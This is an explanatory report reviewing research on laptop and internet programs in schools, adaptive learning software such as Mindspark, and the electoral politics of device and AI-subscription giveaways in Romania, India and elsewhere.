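Laptop programs seem to have done harm in Catalonia. *Computers and students' achievement* (Mora Corral, Escardíbul Ferrà and Di Pietro, 2018) compared cohorts of secondary pupils at the same schools between 2009 and 2016. Scores in Catalan, Spanish, English and mathematics fell by 0.20 to 0.22 "standardised points," or 3.8 to 6.2 percent of the average score, and fell more among boys than girls. These points are probably not standard deviations, since scores measured in standard deviations from the average would average zero, so it would be a mistake to rank the result against the others here. Participation was not random. The study controlled for school characteristics that influenced it, but schools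 that joined because their results were slipping could still make the laptops look harmful.

Hall, Lundin and Sibbmark (2019), in *A laptop for every child?*, studied Swedish lower secondary schools, which had begun at different times to give each pupil a computer. They found no average effect on national tests in mathematics and languages. They did find some signs of harm in mathematics among pupils whose parents had less education, the group such programs most often aim to help.

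The best-known success in the United States is Mooresville, a small school district in North Carolina. It gave pupils laptops as part of a "digital conversion" that also changed teaching materials and trained teachers. Hull and Duch (2017), in *One-To-One Technology and Student Outcomes*, found gains in mathematics. But Mooresville is one district with an unusually ambitious administration, and comparing it with other districts can't separate the effect of the laptops from that of its other changes at the time. Home computers do not seem to have had the same benefit elsewhere in the state. Vigdor and colleagues compared North Carolina pupils' results before and after they got a computer at home, and Yanguas lists their study among those that found harm.

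Argentina's Conectar Igualdad ("Connect Equality") was much larger. The news agency IPS reported that the government had distributed 5.1 million laptops since 2010, enough for all pupils and teachers in public secondary schools. *The effect of ICTs on academic achievement* uses the 2012 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. It matches pupils in the program with pupils outside it who had a similar estimated chance of taking part. It finds significantly higher achievement among those in the program and attributes the difference to the program. But matching can account only for recorded differences, and PISA tests each pupil just once, so the pupils with laptops may already have been ahead when they received them.

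In a master's thesis that used the gradual introduction of Argentina's program, Michel Torino found that young people who had had a laptop for two to four years of secondary school were more likely to hold a registered job and to apply for a state grant for further study. An unpublished paper by Yanguas, which Cueto and colleagues mention briefly, found that more pupils moved up a grade and graduated from secondary school. These results are more encouraging than Uruguay's, but a thesis and an unpublished paper are not enough to establish that the Argentine program worked better.

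The Indian state of Tamil Nadu began giving out free laptops in September 2011 and now includes AI subscriptions with them. *Access to technology and foundational math proficiency among students* estimates that upper secondary pupils who could have received a laptop gained 2.3 percent of the average score in basic mathematics. The gain appeared in 2012 and 2014 but hardly at all in 2013. Irregular deliveries or chance may explain the weaker result that year.

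### Internet access in Peruvian schools

The best evidence that governments should be patient comes from Peru. *Dynamic Impacts of School-based Internet Access on Student Learning* (Kho, Lakdawala and Nakasone, 2021) covers 23,318 public primary schools and the test scores of more than two million second-graders from 2007 to 2016. Many of the schools got internet access during those years, mostly through the national program Plan Huascarán.

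Because connected schools were better equipped and had higher scores to begin with, the researchers measured how each school's scores changed from the year before it got internet access. They used schools that connected at other times or not at all to estimate what would have happened without it. In the first year after connection, scores were 0.028 SD higher in mathematics and 0.018 SD higher in reading. After five years the gains had reached 0.111 and 0.063 SD, and after that they averaged 0.143 and 0.078 SD. In the published version, Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho (2023) note that the short-run estimates alone would have led to different conclusions.

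Every child in the study took the exam near the end of second grade, so children tested five years after their school was connected had spent no more time at a connected school than those tested after two. The schools must have become better at using the internet or improved in some other way.

Kho and colleagues think schools needed time to find the right staff. Connected schools became more likely to have a teacher with computer training, although the paper gives the increase as 30 percent in one place and 57 percent in another. But the increase leveled off after two years while scores continued to rise, so staffing can only be part of the explanation.

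Teachers may have benefited more than pupils did. Six or more years after connection, pupils living near a connected school were 8.8 percentage points more likely to have used the internet in the previous month. If the whole gain of 0.143 SD in mathematics came from these additional users, the effect on each of them would have to be:

0.143 ÷ 0.088 ≈ 1.6 SD

This is implausible, since Kho and colleagues cite gains of 0.18 to 0.59 SD for software designed to teach. The survey probably understates the increase in use, because the researchers had to guess which school each child attended, but not by enough to explain the difference. The internet could also have helped pupils who never used it by improving their lessons. Almost half of public primary school teachers had no internet at home, and teachers most wanted lesson plans, according to a former director of Plan Huascarán.

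The growth is somewhat less certain than it looks from the headline figures. Mathematics scores were already rising by 0.008 SD a year in these schools before they got internet access. This could easily be chance, but if it was a real trend, the gain from the internet after five years would be about 0.08 or 0.09 SD rather than 0.11. When the researchers used only schools with results for every year, the yearly growth was about as large but no longer statistically significant. But the growth persisted when they allowed each of 1,826 districts its own trend. The most likely reading is still a modest gain that increased over several years.

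### Why Peru's laptops showed no such growth

The rural laptop trial used the same second-grade exams and lasted long enough to detect a similar pattern. If the laptops' effects had followed the same path as those of the internet connections, the average gain over the eight exam years would have been about 0.08 SD in mathematics and 0.05 SD in reading. The trial ruled out gains that large, so more time alone was not enough to produce them.

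Cueto and colleagues suggest that the internet may offer something that laptops alone do not. This fits what teachers seem to have wanted, since a connection gives them new material every year, whereas the laptops came with a fixed set of applications and gradually broke. Few laptop schools could have had both, because even by 2019 only about 18 percent of control schools had internet access, and program schools had hardly more. The Lima trial by Malamud and colleagues doesn't contradict this explanation, because they connected homes, not schools, and tested the children after five months, when even school connections would have had almost no measurable effect.

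The two programs' schools were also very different. To qualify for Plan Huascarán, a school needed electricity and a secure computer lab, and larger schools had priority. The laptop trial took place in poor rural schools where teachers taught several grades together. The control schools averaged 61 pupils in 2009 and 33 by 2019, and a school that small is unlikely to hire a computer teacher. Only about a fifth of teachers in program schools reported a visit from a computer specialist, compared with a tenth in control schools, and the extra visits were for repairs rather than teaching advice.

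Morgan Ames's fieldwork in Paraguay, described in *The Charisma Machine* (2019), suggests that better support might not have been enough. Ames, an ethnographer, spent months observing a One Laptop per Child project run by a local nonprofit that provided teacher trainers and repairs. Many children still lost interest in their laptops or had to stop using them when they broke. Those who kept using them mostly wanted music, videos and games, and went to some trouble to get them. A few learned to program, as Negroponte had hoped, but they usually had encouragement from a parent, a teacher or a member of the project's staff. Such fieldwork can't measure an effect on test scores, but it helps explain why the average effect could be close to zero even though a few children got a great deal out of their laptops.

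### What a margin of error leaves out

A margin of error covers only differences that arise by chance. In a study without a lottery, the groups may also differ because someone chose who would get the devices first. In the Uruguayan study, for example, allowing for a separate trend in Montevideo changed the estimate for mathematics by 0.12 SD a year, slightly more than the whole gain that Peruvian schools achieved after five years with the internet.

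The Romanian result is the least affected by this problem and is almost as trustworthy as a trial's, but only for families with incomes near the cutoff. The Peruvian internet study is less reliable. Its result holds only if schools did not start to improve for some other reason at about the time they got connected, which can't be tested directly even with its large sample. The results from Catalonia and Argentina depend even more on how well the researchers accounted for who took part, so we can't be confident that laptops do harm in one place and good in the other.

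These studies cover things that the trials miss. Most of the trials covered children in poor schools or homes, and few followed them for more than a year or two. Yanguas studied an entire country, where every public school pupil had received a laptop, and followed pupils into university. Uruguay's government could have produced stronger evidence, without denying anyone a laptop, by drawing lots to decide which schools got theirs first. Pupils at the same school mostly received their laptops on the same day, and differences within schools made up only about 2 percent of the variation in delivery dates.

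## Trials that changed the software, the teaching or the supervision

Most of the programs covered so far gave out computers and left schools and families to work out how to use them. Other trials paired computers with teaching software, trained teachers or better-informed parents. Their results vary much more than those of the laptop trials, from a gain of 0.37 SD in mathematics in Delhi to a loss of about 0.4 SD in Pakistan.

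### Exercises at the pupil's own level

Mindspark is computer-assisted learning software from an Indian company, Educational Initiatives. Pupils start with a diagnostic test that adapts to their answers. The software then sets exercises at the level they have reached, regardless of their grade, gives quick feedback and moves them on as they improve. Unlike an AI tutor, it works from a fixed stock of questions, so pupils can't use it to write essays.

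Diagnostic results from public schools in the Indian state of Rajasthan show why this might help. The average eighth-grader was at about a fourth-grade level in mathematics, and individual students ranged from second-grade to eighth-grade level. Most students in such a class will be unable to follow a teacher who keeps to the eighth-grade textbook.

Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019), in *Disrupting Education?*, tested Mindspark at after-school learning centers in Delhi. They held a lottery among middle-school pupils who had expressed interest and offered free places to the 314 winners. After four and a half months, winners, whether or not they had attended, scored on average 0.37 SD higher than losers in mathematics, enough to move a median pupil to about the 64th percentile, and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi. The researchers estimated that attending for 90 days would raise scores by 0.6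 SD in mathematics and 0.39 SD in Hindi.

No laptop trial found anything close to this, but the winners also got extra hours of instruction after school, at centers with staff whose only job was to run the program. The trial can't separate the effects of these advantages from those of the software, because no group got the extra hours without Mindspark. The pupils had also volunteered, so they may have been more willing to work than their classmates.

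### Mindspark in school hours

A later trial came closer to separating the effect of the software from that of the extra hours. In *Adapting for scale*, Muralidharan and Singh (2025) moved Mindspark into the ordinary school day in Rajasthan. They grouped 80 public schools into pairs of similar size and randomly chose one school from each pair to receive a computer lab. About 6,500 pupils in grades 1 to 8 then had six 35- to 40-minute lab periods a week, three for mathematics and three for Hindi. This was equivalent to about a quarter of normal lesson time in these subjects in primary school and 40 to 50 percent in middle school. Where there were too few computers, two pupils shared one.

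After 18 months, pupils in the lab schools scored 0.22 SD higher in mathematics and 0.20 SD higher in Hindi than pupils in the control schools. The researchers used their own tests, with questions from outside sources rather than from Mindspark. Pupils in the control schools had improved by 0.47 SD in mathematics and 0.31 SD in Hindi over the same period, so the labs increased normal progress by about half in mathematics and two thirds in Hindi.

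Many middle schools made up for lost lessons by taking time from other subjects, so their pupils still spent about 25 percent more time on mathematics and Hindi than pupils in control schools. But the gains were nearly the same in classes where the total time matched that of the paired control school, so extra time was not necessary for Mindspark to work.

The extra hours may still have helped in Delhi. After four to five months, about as long as the Delhi trial lasted, the Rajasthan pupils had gained 0.15 SD in mathematics and 0.11 SD in Hindi, slightly less than half of what the Delhi pupils gained. The extra hours probably don't explain the whole difference, since the Delhi pupils were volunteers and did not have to share computers. Close to half of the Delhi gain plausibly came from things an ordinary school can reproduce without a longer day.

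The gains also grew more slowly with time, partly because pupils forget some of what they learn. After about 30 months, the gains had reached only 0.24 SD in mathematics and 0.21 SD in Hindi, far less than the first few months' rate of progress would have predicted.

Neither trial raised mathematics marks in school exams. In Rajasthan, the estimated effects on exams in grades 5 and 8 were slightly negative but not significant. This is probably because Mindspark mostly taught material from earlier grades. More than 97 percent of the mathematics questions given to eighth-graders in the second year were below their grade level, and learning to do fourth-grade fractions doesn't help much in an eighth-grade algebra exam. In Delhi, pupils in the top third, who worked closer to grade level, did improve in school exams.

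In Peru, Cueto and colleagues found no gain from laptops on national exams, and Cristia and colleagues found none on tests they gave pupils themselves. The null results are therefore less likely to be due to the use of national exams.

### How much personalization contributes

Matching exercises to each pupil's level may not explain all of Mindspark's success. De Barros and Ganimian (2023) tested that feature separately in a trial with 1,528 pupils in grades 6 to 8 at 15 public schools in Rajasthan. All the pupils used adaptive software, but they were randomly assigned either to work at their own level or to open only the activities for their official grade.

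After nine months, the two groups did equally well in mathematics on average. But among pupils who started with low scores, those who worked at their own level were 0.22 SD ahead. Personalization seems to help most when a pupil is far behind. For other pupils, much of the benefit of such software may come from features both groups had, such as regular practice with feedback.

Muralidharan and Singh, by contrast, found similar gains for pupils at all starting levels. They compared Mindspark with ordinary lessons, while de Barros and Ganimian compared two versions of the same software, so the two results are compatible. An average or strong pupil may gain from either version.

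### Videos for the teacher, tablets for the pupil

Replacing lessons with computers has often failed elsewhere. A program that did so in the Indian state of Gujarat lowered test scores, according to IndiaSpend's *Tech, If Used Correctly, Could Transform Learning in India's Govt Schools*. Muralidharan and Singh cite similarly disappointing results from Colombia, where teachers had trouble fitting the software into their subjects, and from Brazil, where a large program using Khan Academy had no effect on average. What the teacher does during the computer lesson may explain part of the difference in results.

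Two trials in Pakistani middle schools are the clearest evidence for this. *Engaging Teachers with Technology Increased Achievement, Bypassing Teachers Did Not* (Beg, Halim and colleagues, 2022) tested short videos of experts explaining topics from the mathematics and science curriculum. In one trial, teachers used the videos in their own lessons. Four months later, their pupils scored 0.3 SD higher than the control group, having made 60 percent more progress. Pupils and teachers came to school more often, and more pupils passed the government exams.

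In the other trial, pupils received similar content on their own tablets, and their scores fell by about 0.4 SD, enough to move a median pupil down to about the 34th percentile. Beg and colleagues report that the tablets grouped the videos by unit and let users choose which to watch, if any. This may help explain the loss, because a teacher who has to cover a unit will probably choose the relevant video, but a 12-year-old may not.

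Schools were randomly chosen for each program but not randomly assigned between the two, so the trials also differ in other ways, and the 0.7 SD difference between them can't be attributed solely to involving a teacher. Still, similar material helped in one trial and did harm in the other, so good content alone doesn't make a device safe.

### Devices for supervisors, teachers or pupils in Kenya

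A 2013 trial in Kenya compared three ways of distributing devices within the Primary Math and Reading Initiative (PRIMR), which gave schools books, lesson plans and teacher training. Some schools received tablets for their tutors, the government advisers who visited classrooms to help teachers. Others received tablets for the teachers, and others received e-readers for the pupils. Control schools received neither PRIMR nor the devices.

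Lang'o, Kwayumba and Koko, in *Tangerine®:Class for data-informed instructional decision making in Kenya*, report that second-graders' reading improved by 0.44 SD where tutors had tablets, 0.47 SD where teachers had them and 0.35 SD where pupils had e-readers. These gains, which would be among the largest from technology anywhere, can't be attributed to the devices alone because all three groups also received the rest of PRIMR. Piper, Zuilkowski and colleagues (2016), in *Does technology improve reading outcomes?*, found that adding devices to PRIMR did not raise reading scores significantly more than PRIMR alone.

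These figures also don't show that teachers should get tablets before pupils do. The researchers assigned whole administrative zones to the versions, with only two zones for each, so one zone with unusually good schools could have changed the ranking. An earlier analysis, *Kenya's ICT policy in practice* (Piper, Jepkemei and colleagues, 2015), found no significant difference between the three versions.

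The versions differed much more in cost than in learning. A tutor's tablet serves many classrooms, a teacher's tablet serves one class and an e-reader serves one child. RTI International, the research organization that ran the program, concluded in *Kenya Primary Math and Reading (PRIMR) Initiative* that tablets for tutors and coaches were the most cost-effective use of technology. The tutors' salaries were not an extra cost, because monthly school visits were already part of their job. If three options produce similar learning, a government should choose the cheapest, and in Kenya the cheapest option gave tablets to tutors and no devices to children.

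### What the training consisted of

Kenyan teachers who received tablets had five days of training in January and four-day refresher courses in May and August. That was more than twice the week planned in Peru, but the content of the training probably mattered more than its length. About one hour of the first course covered operating a tablet, and three and a half hours covered testing pupils and using the testing software, Tangerine:Class. Much of the rest covered PRIMR's teaching methods.

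Teachers used Tangerine:Class to record how well each pupil read, see which pupils needed similar help and get suggestions about what to teach next. The software had a narrow purpose, and teachers understood its graphs easily. Testing pupils one by one was harder, and some teachers took several months to learn to do it without using up too much class time. When trainers noticed this problem, they added it to the refresher courses.

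Program staff and tutors also visited each school at least twice a month, watched lessons and offered help. Lang'o and colleagues call this support "absolutely critical" and note that pupils read better where tutors visited more often. That correlation is weak evidence, because tutors may have preferred to visit well-run schools that were easy to reach. But regular visits would have exposed the problems with testing much sooner than an end-of-year exam.

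Mindspark required much less of teachers in Rajasthan. They attended an orientation and could see their pupils' progress on a dashboard, but the software did the teaching. Each school had a lab assistant, paid about $150 a month, who kept the computers running and helped pupils log in. The assistants had no training in mathematics or Hindi and did not teach those subjects. Teachers were supposed to accompany their classes and answer questions, but observers found them in the lab only about half the time.

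In Pakistan, the successful program trained teachers to use the videos in lessons they already had to give. In all three countries, adults knew what the device was for and when pupils or teachers should use it. Peru's teachers lacked that kind of guidance.

### Text messages to parents in Chile

Supervision is harder to arrange at home. In Romania, grades seemed to suffer less where parents had rules about homework, but those rules were not randomly assigned. In *Parental Monitoring and Children's Internet Use*, Gallego, Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2020) ran a randomized trial to test whether better information would change what parents and children do.

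The experiment involved 7,707 families in Chile whose children had received a free computer and a year of free internet access through a government program, Yo Elijo mi PC ("I choose my PC"). The program was for seventh-graders with good grades from poor households. Only 23 percent of participants had internet at home before it started. By the time of the experiment, the children were online for about three hours a day, and more than three quarters of parents thought this was too much or wanted more control over it.

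For 14 weeks, every parent received a weekly text message expressing hope that the child was making good use of the laptop. In one group, the message also gave the amount of data the child had downloaded in a recent week, along with the figure for a typical child. Another group was offered help installing parental control software, and a third group received both the figures and the offer.

Children whose parents received the figures used 6 to 10 percent less internet. If time online fell by the same proportion as data use, that is about 11 to 19 minutes a day. The reduction continued in the months after the messages stopped. It was largest among children who used the internet heavily but whose parents had not thought it was too much, which suggests that these parents had not known how much their children were online. Some parents responded with punishments and others with calm discussions.

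Offering parents control software had no significant effect. Only 15 percent of parents who got the offer installed the software with the researchers' help, and their children's internet use did not fall in the following days. Gallego and colleagues think low-income parents face considerable obstacles in using such tools. Messages that came on the same day every week reduced internet use more than messages on random days.

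It is unclear whether any of this helped children learn, because the researchers did not study learning. They knew how much data children used, but not what for. Most of the experiment also took place during the summer vacation, when less time online was unlikely to mean more homework.

A more recent experiment suggests that informing families can improve learning in some settings. Beam, Mukherjee and Navarro Sola (2025) tested several approaches with more than 7,500 households in a low-income country. Providing information was the only one that raised achievement, with mathematics scores rising by 0.15 SD. That is similar to the gain in the first few months of Mindspark in Rajasthan, although the two trials used different tests and pupils.

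### What reviews of the research conclude

Muralidharan and Singh cite several reviews of this literature, including Escueta and colleagues (2020) and Rodriguez-Segura (2022). They describe the evidence as mixed overall, but with two clear themes: hardware alone does not improve learning, and computer-assisted learning is promising when it adds to teaching time.

Philip Oreopoulos, a co-author of the 2020 review, is also cautious about the software. He writes in *Teaching Teachers To Use Computer Assisted Learning* that the evidence in its favor comes from small pilot programs, mostly in developed countries. He adds that pupils often lack the motivation to use the software outside school, and that using it in school requires teachers to change how they work.

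The Rajasthan trial was large, took place in a poor setting, and produced gains even though the software replaced lessons instead of adding to them. But it is one trial of one product, and several other attempts to replace lessons with software have failed. A government that bought different software and put it in a computer lab would have little reason to expect the same result.

### Whether the successes survive growth

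A weakness of most of the favorable trials is that the people who built or ran the program often helped test it, and they may have run it with more care than a ministry would. The program in Pakistan came from the Punjab provincial government and a university in Lahore where two of the researchers worked. Lang'o and colleagues worked for RTI International when they reported the Kenyan results. In Rajasthan, Educational Initiatives selected the 80 schools, bought the hardware and set up the labs, although the researchers designed the tests and schools were assigned to the program at random.

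This objection is partly right. When Mindspark grew from 314 pupils to about 6,500, its effect on each pupil over a similar period fell by roughly half. But the annual cost per pupil also fell, from $180 in Delhi to about $40 in the first two years in Rajasthan. Schools used the computers for more hours of the day and didn't need to rent a separate building. The larger program therefore produced about twice as much learning per dollar.

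Rajasthan made the program cheaper still in the third year, when each lab assistant had to cover three or four schools and the annual cost per pupil fell to about $25. At first, pupils used Mindspark only half as much as the year before. The people in charge saw this in the software's records and worked with schools to fix it, and use returned to its previous level within about four months. Over the whole year, use was about 15 percent lower than the year before.

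The estimated benefit of a year of Mindspark fell from 0.14 to 0.10 SD in mathematics and from 0.12 to 0.07 SD in Hindi. Muralidharan and Singh attribute the decline to lower use, because pupils seemed to learn as much from each hour as before. But if learning is proportional to use, a 15 percent drop in use should have left gains of about 0.12 SD in mathematics and 0.10 SD in Hindi. The rest of the decline could be chance, since the differences between the two years are not statistically significant. Lab periods may also have continued to replace normal lessons even when the computers stood idle, so that pupils missed lessons without using the software.

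A drop in hours of use is a helpful warning sign that this kind of software is losing its effect, whatever the exact size of the loss. Muralidharan and Singh mention a similar pattern in American trials of intensive tutoring, where pupils in larger programs learned as much per hour as those in smaller ones but received far fewer hours. They also cite a more abrupt failure, in which the cheaper version of a highly effective literacy program did serious harm.

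By the 2024–25 school year, Mindspark was running in more than 2,200 government schools in 13 Indian states and reaching about 266,000 pupils, according to J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India*. Muralidharan and Singh propose to forecast its effects in these schools from pupils' recorded hours. This is cheaper than testing every pupil, but it relies on a relationship between hours and effects observed in 40 schools that already had the rooms and power supply for a lab. The program's cost will depend on what schools already own. The third-year version in Rajasthan would have cost about $11 per pupil if the computers had already been in place.

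Kenya moved to a national program more quickly. After the 2013 trial, the government decided to give tablets to all 1,056 tutors and coaches in the country. Piper, Oyanga and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing large-scale instructional technology in Kenya*, surveyed the result and found that the tablets were used frequently, that accountability had increased and that learning had improved. The survey suggests that the tablets were used, but it is much weaker evidence that they improved reading, particularly since the original trial had found no significant benefit from adding tablets to books, lesson plans and coaching.

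## Why governments give out devices and AI subscriptions

Governments kept buying computers for pupils long after trials had found that computers alone did little for learning. One explanation is that politicians gain more from handing things out than from improving lessons. A family that gets a laptop can see what it has gained. Laptops are also quick to deliver, because a ministry can order a million from a few manufacturers and hand them out within one term of office. And a politician can launch the scheme and present the first laptops, so recipients know whom to thank.

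Better teaching has none of these advantages. In Peruvian schools that got internet access, mathematics scores took five years to rise by 0.11 standard deviations, a gain few parents would notice. Teachers, principals and former ministers could all claim some of the credit. A politician who wants to be re-elected therefore has a reason to buy more access than is useful for learning, and less training than teachers need to use it.

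This argument is plausible, but each part is open to doubt. Voters may not reward giveaways, politicians may sincerely want to help poorer students, and ministries may neglect training because it is hard to organize.

### Who gained votes from Romania's vouchers

The best evidence on how voters respond comes from Romania's 200-euro computer vouchers, the program that seems to have lowered children's grades. *Targeted Government Spending and Political Preferences* (Pop-Eleches and Pop-Eleches, 2012) examines how the vouchers affected support for the parties in power.

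The study covers the 2005 round, in which 27,555 families, or 53 percent of applicants, received a voucher. The income cutoff turned out to be about 506,000 lei (then $17) a month per family member. For a family of four just below the cutoff, the voucher was worth more than three months' income.

Between May and July 2007, almost two years after the vouchers arrived, Gallup's Romanian branch interviewed 852 applicants in two counties, about half of them winners. The interviewers didn't mention the vouchers until the end, so that nobody would be thinking about the gift while answering the questions about politics.

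On average, winners and losers gave almost the same answers. About 73 percent of winners and 72 percent of losers intended to vote, and 43 and 45 percent respectively supported the governing parties. But the winners were poorer, so the researchers used a regression discontinuity, as Malamud and Pop-Eleches did for children's grades:

political outcome = δ × (1 if income is below the cutoff, otherwise 0) + f(income) + background

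Here f(income) shows how the outcome changes with income, using a straight line on each side of the cutoff. Background covers age, education, ethnicity and whether a person lives in a town. The term δ is the estimated effect of winning.

Winning a voucher raised the share of people who intended to vote by 25.8 percentage points and the share who supported the governing parties by 15.5 points. *Government Spending and Pocketbook Voting*, a working paper by Pop-Eleches and Pop-Eleches, had reported the same figures. The published article adds that, if the vouchers had no effect, a jump in voting intentions this large would occur in about 1 in 500 studies, compared with about 1 in 15 for the jump in support.

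The published article adds a check that suggests the first figure is too high. When the researchers used only families with incomes closer to the cutoff, the rise in voting intentions fell to between 11 and 16 points and was no longer statistically significant. The rise in support for the government stayed at 13 to 15 points, though with a wide margin of error. The voting figures also come from what people told an interviewer they intended to do, not from actual votes. The vouchers probably helped the governing parties, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

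Voucher winners mainly credited the local governments that administered the program. Their trust in local government rose by about one point on a ten-point scale, but their trust in the central government, which paid for the program, did not rise measurably. In towns run by one of the national governing parties, winning a voucher increased support for the government by almost 21 points. In other towns, the increase was about 6 points and could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of town is only weakly significant.

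Winners also rated politicians' intentions more highly, but not their competence or the government's overall performance. This fits the incentive argument, because it suggests that a giveaway can win support without convincing people that the government is good at its job.

### The party that started it lost

The program's history complicates the idea that voters reward its creator. The office of Adrian Năstase, the Social Democratic prime minister, proposed the vouchers, and parliament adopted them unanimously in June 2004. The government announced the first voucher winners less than two months before the November election, which it narrowly lost.

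The center-right coalition that took over kept its rival's program and increased the number of vouchers each year, from 25,051 in 2004 to more than 38,000 in 2007, by which time every applicant received one. The 2007 survey suggests why this made political sense. Winning a voucher in 2005 had almost no effect on support for the Social Democrats, even though they had started the program a year earlier. Voters seem to have credited whoever was in office when the voucher arrived.

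The Social Democrats' defeat is not strong evidence that vouchers fail to win votes, because the program was tiny by the standards of a national election. Suppose two adults in each of the 25,051 winning families had responded as strongly as people did in the later survey:

25,051 × 2 × 0.155 ≈ 7,800 extra supporters

Vouchers are an expensive way to win votes. If one adult per family responds, each additional supporter costs about 1,300 euros. But taxpayers pay and the party benefits, so a program that is poor value for the country can still appeal to the people running it.

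### Three laptop schemes in Tamil Nadu

Three ruling parties in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu have had laptop schemes since 2011. The AIADMK promised free laptops in its election manifesto that year. After it won, the government planned to give out 6.8 million over five years, according to ELCOT, the state's electronics corporation.

The rival DMK party, which had since come to power, launched its own scheme on 5 January 2026, about three months before a state election. ThePrint's *TN CM Stalin launches laptop scheme for college students* reports that the government planned to give two million laptops to college students, half of them in a first phase costing 20 billion rupees (2,000 crore). Each laptop came with six months of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an AI search assistant. The chief minister, M. K. Stalin, told the students, "You win and we will also win." He called AI "the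 second fire given to humans" and described the laptop as an opportunity rather than a gift.

Edappadi K. Palaniswami, leader of the opposition AIADMK, said the government was giving devices to older students "purely to target 10 lakh votes" (one million), Lokmat Times reported. His own party had given laptops to school pupils, most of whom were too young to vote. Deputy Chief Minister Udhayanidhi Stalin replied that the plan was in the 2025–26 budget and so was not an election-time announcement, according to The Week's *Deputy CM Udhayanidhi hits out at Palaniswami over free laptop scheme*. Both could be right, since a government can budget for a program early and still welcome its arrival just before an election.

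The DMK government lost the election anyway. The Election Commission of India's *General Election to Assembly Constituencies* (2026) shows that the DMK won 59 of 234 seats, while the TVK, a new party founded by the film actor C. Joseph Vijay, won 108. Stalin lost his own seat. Deccan Herald's *Tamil Nadu Assembly election results 2026* (2026) attributes the result to voters being tired of the incumbents and the DMK being overconfident.

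Vijay's government then did much the same as Romania's new coalition. Its first budget, in August, put another 2,000 crore rupees into laptops for college students, through a program now called the Vetri Laptop Scheme. "Vetri," also spelled "vettri," means victory and is part of the new ruling party's name, according to Open's *Tamil Nadu Assembly Election 2026* (2026). Prokerala's *Tamil Nadu CM sanctions Rs 2000 crore for free laptops* reports that Vijay approved the scheme in November and will head the committee that supervises it. The order also covers students on longer professional courses who did not get laptops under the previous government.

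A new government has a reason to keep a laptop program, because canceling it takes something away from identifiable families, while renaming the program can get the new government the credit. Still, not every education program survives a change of government. South Korea's AI textbooks lost their official status soon after one.

### Whether giveaways win elections

Uttar Pradesh, another Indian state, is the usual counterexample. Its chief minister, Akhilesh Yadav, began giving laptops to students after his party won in 2012 and eventually distributed 1.8 million, according to Gulf News. His government advertised this and other benefits with about 10 million pocket calendars, 5 million wall calendars carrying his picture and more than 150 promotional films. He lost badly in 2017, even though surveys found that the intended recipients had received their benefits and many young people had told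 journalists they would vote for him because of the laptops.

The political scientists Pradeep Chhibber and Rahul Verma describe this campaign in *Why vote buying doesn't work in India*, a book excerpt published by ThePrint. They argue that Indian voters do not trade votes for favors, mainly because the ballot is secret and nobody can punish a voter who takes the laptop and votes for someone else. This is a good objection to the idea that politicians buy votes, but a weaker one to the incentive argument, which requires only that some recipients feel grateful. Romania also had a secret ballot, and its government could not make the vouchers conditional on loyalty, but support still seems to have risen.

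An election defeat is weak evidence of how many votes a giveaway won, because nobody knows how the government would have done without it. Governments that expect to lose may also give away more. In Tamil Nadu, the possible gain was small in any case. If the DMK had delivered all one million laptops on time, and the laptops had swayed recipients at the rate Romanian vouchers apparently did, the party would have gained about 155,000 votes, or roughly 660 per seat. That could not have closed the gap with the TVK, which won about 35 percent of the vote to the DMK's 24 percent (Rediff, 2026), although parents' votes might have added to the gain.

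Research on other government benefits is also mixed. Pop-Eleches and Pop-Eleches cite research that found a cash program in Uruguay raised support for the government by 11 to 14 percent, but also studies of Brazil and Mexico that found voters did little to reward public spending. In Sweden, voters responded when social spending was promised but not when it was later delivered.

This evidence better fits a weaker version of the incentive argument. In the Gulf News column, Shivam Vij argues that giveaways alone don't win Indian elections, but that a party without any is "taking a big risk." He adds that voters resent the end of an old scheme but soon want a new one. If he is right, parties may keep matching one another's offers even when none gains much, which would explain why three parties in one state each offered a laptop scheme.

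Malta's AI scheme is harder to interpret. On 27 April 2026, the prime minister called an election for 30 May, nine months early, according to EDMO's *Malta general election 2026* (2026). The government launched the free subscriptions two weeks before the vote. A commentary in The Malta Independent (2026) called the campaign "excessively transactional" because of the benefits offered to pensioners, parents, carers and first-time buyers. But the government had announced the AI scheme the previous October, so it did not invent it for the campaign. The governing Labour Party won by just under 22,000 votes, down from 39,474 at the previous election, according to Levy's *Malta* (2026). We can't tell from these figures whether the subscriptions helped the party.

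### Equal access as a motive

Officials who say they want equal access may well mean it. Romania's government awarded computer vouchers by a published income rule that local politicians could not override, though it could have let mayors choose the recipients. The vouchers also increased computer ownership. Two years later, families just below the income cutoff were 34 percentage points more likely to own a computer than those just above it.

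It is hard to tell a government's wish to help people from its wish to win votes, because the people who need help are often people whose votes it wants. Poor rural families needed help to buy a computer, and they were also the Social Democrats' most reliable supporters. Tamil Nadu's government says its laptops will help students from lower- and middle-income families who might struggle to buy one, and these students are also old enough to vote.

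Political incentives affect even a minister who cares only about fairness, because it is easier to get money for a program that colleagues expect to be popular. For pupils, the motive matters less than whether the government then checks what they learn. In Malaysia, the government has added 100,000 free AI subscriptions for young people after an encouraging response to the scheme (Abd. Halim, 2026, *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda*). Demand is a reasonable measure of whether people want access, but it is not evidence that they learn more.

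### Whether governments neglect training

Tamil Nadu's laptop budget offers some support for the claim that governments spend too little on training. *On TN Govt Laptop* (2026), by the state's free-software group FSFTN, puts the price of each laptop in the DMK's scheme at about 18,500 to 21,000 rupees. The first phase had 20,000 rupees per student, so the hardware took nearly all of that, and any training for students or their teachers had to come from another program.

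The new government's priorities look similar at first. It budgeted 2,000 crore rupees for laptops and 300 crore for modernizing government schools, according to PRS Legislative Research. The same budget includes 812 crore for gold coins and silk saris for brides and 560 crore for gold rings for newborns. Outlook Business reports that a new course in AI and machine learning at 50 industrial training institutes will teach 24,000 people and get 10 crore, which is 0.5% of one year's laptop budget.

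But these comparisons cover only new schemes, which are the ones politicians announce. The laptop money equals less than 4 percent of the state's 56,267 crore rupee budget for education, sports and culture. Alongside its heavy spending on access, the government is extending a school program in AI, robotics and digital tools, now in 5,000 schools, to another 2,600, and it plans to train 500,000 young people in AI by 2031.

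Peru's experience suggests a less political explanation for poor training. The government planned a course for teachers, but it didn't reach many of them. A ministry can buy laptops with one contract, but to train teachers it has to find trainers, get them to remote schools and release teachers from their classes. Even a government with no interest in re-election might buy the laptops and fail to train the teachers.

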